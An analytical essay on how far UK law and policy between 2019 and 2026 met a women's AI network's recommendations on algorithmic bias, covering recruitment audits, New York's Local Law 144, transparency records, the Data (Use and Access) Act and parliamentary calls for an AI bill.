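On 25 February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, put the comparison with medicines to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and asked which regulators could block an AI system before anyone used it. His only example was the conditions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. He said regulators otherwise mostly check compliance after release, and he thought AI was more like the internet than a medicine. The exchange appears in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' uncorrected transcript,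 *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Computer Weekly reported from the same inquiry that the ICO, the communications regulator Ofcom and the equality regulator have no power to refuse or pre-approve AI products.

Narayan has a point about general-purpose models. The same model can write a poem or rank job applicants, so approving it would reveal little about how well it ranks applicants. But this is an argument for licensing particular uses, as medicines licences do. Britain already does something similar for software that diagnoses patients. Under rules that predate the launch, manufacturers must show that such software meets the requirements for medical devices before they sell it.

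Narayan also cited the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release. Companies give it access voluntarily. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias, so the institute wouldn't help a woman whose CV a recruitment tool had rejected.

In October 2020, Carly Kind, then director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, suggested something between this and a licence. In evidence published as the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020), she said companies were testing technologies on the public, and she proposed some kind of quality check before deployment. She did not want a "regulatory bottleneck" and thought it too early to rush into legislation.

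### An auditor with the power to fine

The ICO comes closest to the regulator the network wanted. Simon McDougall, its deputy commissioner, told the same Liaison Committee session that the ICO had published practical guidance as part of its AI auditing framework. The guidance covered the whole life of a system, from the business case to measuring the results after launch. Clement-Jones asked whether the ICO needed a broader remit that explicitly included AI. McDougall thought such a remit would be difficult to define. He saw no "really big gap", because most of the hard cases involved personal data and so already came under the ICO.

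The ICO has since audited recruitment software. *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024) reported that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names. The ICO made nearly 300 recommendations. This is the kind of work the network wanted, but the suppliers had agreed to the audits, and the ICO was enforcing data protection law.

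The equality regulator still cannot fine an employer for discriminating, a gap in the law that already existed in 2019. The CDEI reviewed algorithmic bias in recruitment, financial services, policing and local government, and concluded in November 2020 that dealing with it did not require a new regulator or an Act of Parliament at that stage. When an MP later asked what guidance had followed, the government replied that the Equality Act already covers discrimination by algorithm, according to Parallel Parliament. That is correct, but it doesn't help anyone find the discrimination, and a rejected applicant can sue only if she suspects that something went wrong.

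The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics in public office, also decided against a separate regulator in its report *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, published on 10 February 2020. Lord Stunell, one of its members, told the Lords two days later that the committee wanted every existing regulator to take responsibility for AI in its own field, with the CDEI overseeing the whole. Taylor had made much the same case to MPs the day before the network's launch, and it was the settled view for several years.

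### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires bias audits of software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate.

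The law sets no pass mark, so the retailer in the invented example, whose software shortlisted women at half the rate of men, would publish a ratio of 0.5 and could keep using the tool under this law. American discrimination law would still apply, and the published figure might help a woman who sued. That gives an employer with a bad result a good reason not to publish it, especially as the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

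To test how many employers were complying, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites as a job applicant might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in twenty had visibly published an audit. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such software. Others may have decided that the law didn't apply to them because a manager made the real decision, and nobody outside the company could check. The researchers called this "null compliance" because a missing report could mean either a breach or an exemption.

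The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same 32. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the auditors rang the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department.

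These numbers count against the network's second recommendation where it relies on complaints, since applicants rarely know that software rejected them. A British regulator would need to choose its own targets and demand documents from companies that claim to be exempt. The law would also have to define which tools it covers rather than let each employer decide. The ICO has stronger powers than the New York department, including compulsory audits and much larger fines, so New York's failure doesn't show that mandatory audits can't work. But any regulator would need enough staff. As Lord St John of Bletso told the Lords in the 2020 debate, only a small share of public-sector algorithms could reasonably be audited.

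### Certificates and impact assessments

Britain has no Certificate of Fairness. A company can pay an outside body to certify it against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, but the certificate covers how the company manages AI and doesn't show that a particular tool treats women fairly. Certification is voluntary and doesn't reduce liability. Taylor told the Liaison Committee that the CDEI was working on ways to check AI systems but didn't want passing a test to mean that a system was "good to go". He also warned that there are so many measures of bias that an organisation's algorithm would always fail at least one, and that the organisation would have to be open about which measure it had chosen.

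The demand for impact assessments has been met more fully, largely because data protection law already required many of them in 2019. The courts have since given equality checks more legal weight for public bodies. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man who had challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition. The court found that the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, and that the supplier's refusal to disclose its training data for commercial reasons did not excuse the force from this duty. A force that settles for blacked-out documents, as in the case Darren Jones described to Taylor in 2019, is now taking a legal risk.

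The ruling rests on the public sector equality duty, which predates the launch and requires public bodies to consider equality in their work. The duty doesn't require a written assessment. However, the government's June 2020 procurement guidelines recommend an equality impact assessment alongside the data protection one, according to an April 2021 answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces. The government developed the guidelines with the World Economic Forum, and the answer doesn't mention the network.

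Private companies have no equivalent duty. Chakrabarti asked Narayan whether anyone, public or private, had to meet conditions such as an impact assessment or a disclosure before deploying AI. Narayan said he had no single answer covering all the regimes.

### Telling people that software decided

Clement-Jones opened the Lords debate of 12 February 2020 by asking what the government had done to assess algorithmic decisions in the public sector. He cited a Guardian investigation that found about 140 of 408 councils used privately developed risk assessment tools, mostly for benefits. He wanted a minister to take responsibility for mandatory bias testing, audits and a register of the algorithms in use. These demands were much tougher than the voluntary scheme his committee had proposed for industry in 2018, but they covered only public bodies. When Lord Deben asked him to include dating agencies,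 he said that regulating the private sector was a different matter.

The debate is also a fair test of the network's influence, because Clement-Jones had spoken at its launch a year earlier. He credited the Commons Science and Technology Committee, the Law Society, the innovation foundation Nesta and the campaign groups Liberty and Big Brother Watch. Neither he nor anyone else in the debate mentioned Women Leading in AI.

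The minister, Baroness Barran, promised a reply to the standards committee "in due course" and hoped the CDEI would look at a duty to declare algorithms. The reply, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021), took fifteen months. By then, the CDEI's bias review had recommended that public bodies be required to be open about algorithms that significantly influence important decisions about people. Baroness Rock, a CDEI board member, had told the Lords that the CDEI would not recommend new obligations lightly.

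In November 2021 the government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a standard form for such disclosures. Departments use it to describe what a tool does, why they have it and how staff oversee it. The government made the records compulsory for central departments in February 2024, through policy rather than law. The Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025. That December the barrister Louise Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that departments were still leaving tools out (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025, uncorrected evidence). She wanted Parliament to put the standard into law.

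The records only partly meet the network's demand. A journalist can use them to find out that a department has a fraud-detection tool, but a woman who loses her benefits can't use them to find out whether the tool flagged her.

The main law on individual decisions is now the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Previously, an organisation could leave a significant decision entirely to software only if the person had consented, a contract made it necessary or another law allowed it. The Act removed most of those limits, except for decisions using sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, but it requires organisations to tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that campaigners thought the Act had weakened protection.

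That seems right overall, but the Act does improve on the old rules by counting a decision as fully automated if no human had a "meaningful" involvement in it. This should close the grey area that MPs pointed out in 2018. The duty also covers banks and private employers, which the network had left out. However, it doesn't require organisations to explain what would have changed the result, which was the most useful part of the fifth recommendation.

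In the same session, Ellen Lefley of the law reform charity JUSTICE identified a larger gap. If an official takes a real part in a decision, the person affected has no matching right to know that AI was involved. She said the Home Office had just released evidence that facial recognition software, which police had used for over a year, was 100 times more inaccurate for black women than for white women. Nobody had to tell the people arrested whether the software had played a part in their cases.

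### Jobs and skills

No British law requires a company to publish the effect of AI on its workforce, offer retraining to the people AI replaces or pay into a fund for them. Ordinary redundancy law applies whether the cause is software or falling orders. Large employers pay an apprenticeship levy, but it began in 2017, before the principles, and is based on payroll, so a company pays the same rate whether or not it automates. A digital skills fund could have worked the same way, which would have avoided the need to prove that AI caused a job loss.

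The government has done more to bring women into the field. It funded master's courses that let graduates of other subjects move into AI and data science, with scholarships for underrepresented groups. According to the April 2021 answer in Parallel Parliament, 1,265 students started in the first year. Women made up 40% of them and received 76% of the scholarships. That 40% was well above women's share of jobs in AI, but courses for graduates don't help the low-skilled workers Colebrook had worried about.

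The tenth recommendation is therefore the one that a public programme has followed most closely. The answer does not indicate that the idea came from the network, and the House of Lords committee had already called for investment in skills in April 2018.

### The same demands in 2026

Two people connected with the launch were by then well placed to press for these measures. Allison Gardner won Stoke-on-Trent South for Labour in July 2024, joined the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee and now chairs the all-party parliamentary group on AI. Clement-Jones co-chaired the group in 2025, according to STAI CDT's *Madeleine Waller hosts event with Lord Clement-Jones about Regulating AI* (2025).

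Clement-Jones had introduced his own bill, the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill, in September 2024. It would have made public bodies assess the impact of an algorithm before using it, publish a record of it and tell people when it affected a decision about them. It would also have stopped them from buying systems that nobody could scrutinise. These requirements are very close to the network's fourth and fifth recommendations, and the bill added the deadline that the fourth lacked. But they are just as close to what he had asked for in the 2020 debate, when he named other sources. The government didn't back the bill, and it didn't become law before the parliamentary session ended.

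The Conservative peer Lord Holmes has proposed a wider bill, with an AI authority that would look for gaps between the existing regulators. Lefley thought this was a good middle ground because each regulator would keep its expertise while the authority watched for anything they missed. In a February briefing, Holmes (2026) argued that Britain could no longer accept a voluntary, "wait and see" approach.

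The government had promised its own bill, but only for the most advanced models. A witness told UK Parliament in autumn 2025 that the consultation had been delayed and that ministers described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". MPs kept asking much the same questions. On 11 February 2026, almost exactly seven years after James's reply, Narayan answered one about protecting job applicants from discrimination by AI. His reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Recruitment* (2026), began with the government's commitment to removing barriers to AI adoption.

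Opinion in Parliament has changed more than the law. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator, which the Lords had thought unnecessary in 2018 and the standards committee had rejected in 2020. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wanted the regulator to have "the teeth to ensure enforcement", according to its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee also went further than the network on who should be responsible. It objected that large developers pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to find the faults. Its 20 recommendations would place duties on developers as well, as Rijo noted in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). In the retailer's case, the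 vendor would also have had to look for the bias. The network had not said whether vendors should have to do this, and its offer of reduced liability leaned towards giving them less responsibility.

Campaigners took up the committee's proposals that autumn. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), addressed to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, rights groups and academics complained that the government had missed its 14 November deadline for replying to the committee. They asked for binding duties on everyone from developers to users, bans on some uses and an independent body with the power to hold companies to account. The signatories included JUSTICE, Big Brother Watch and Glitch, a charity that works against online abuse of women.

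The government replied on 20 November, stressing the role of the existing regulators, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported. Ten days later Burnham told senior MPs that international agreement should come before a British AI bill, and he set no date for the bill. He hopes the G20 countries will agree common safeguards in November 2027. His main concern is advanced AI that helps to build its successors, so an agreement might well leave the rules on recruitment software unchanged. Separately, ministers added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). Burnham accepted that the bill would not deal with all the problems AI raises.
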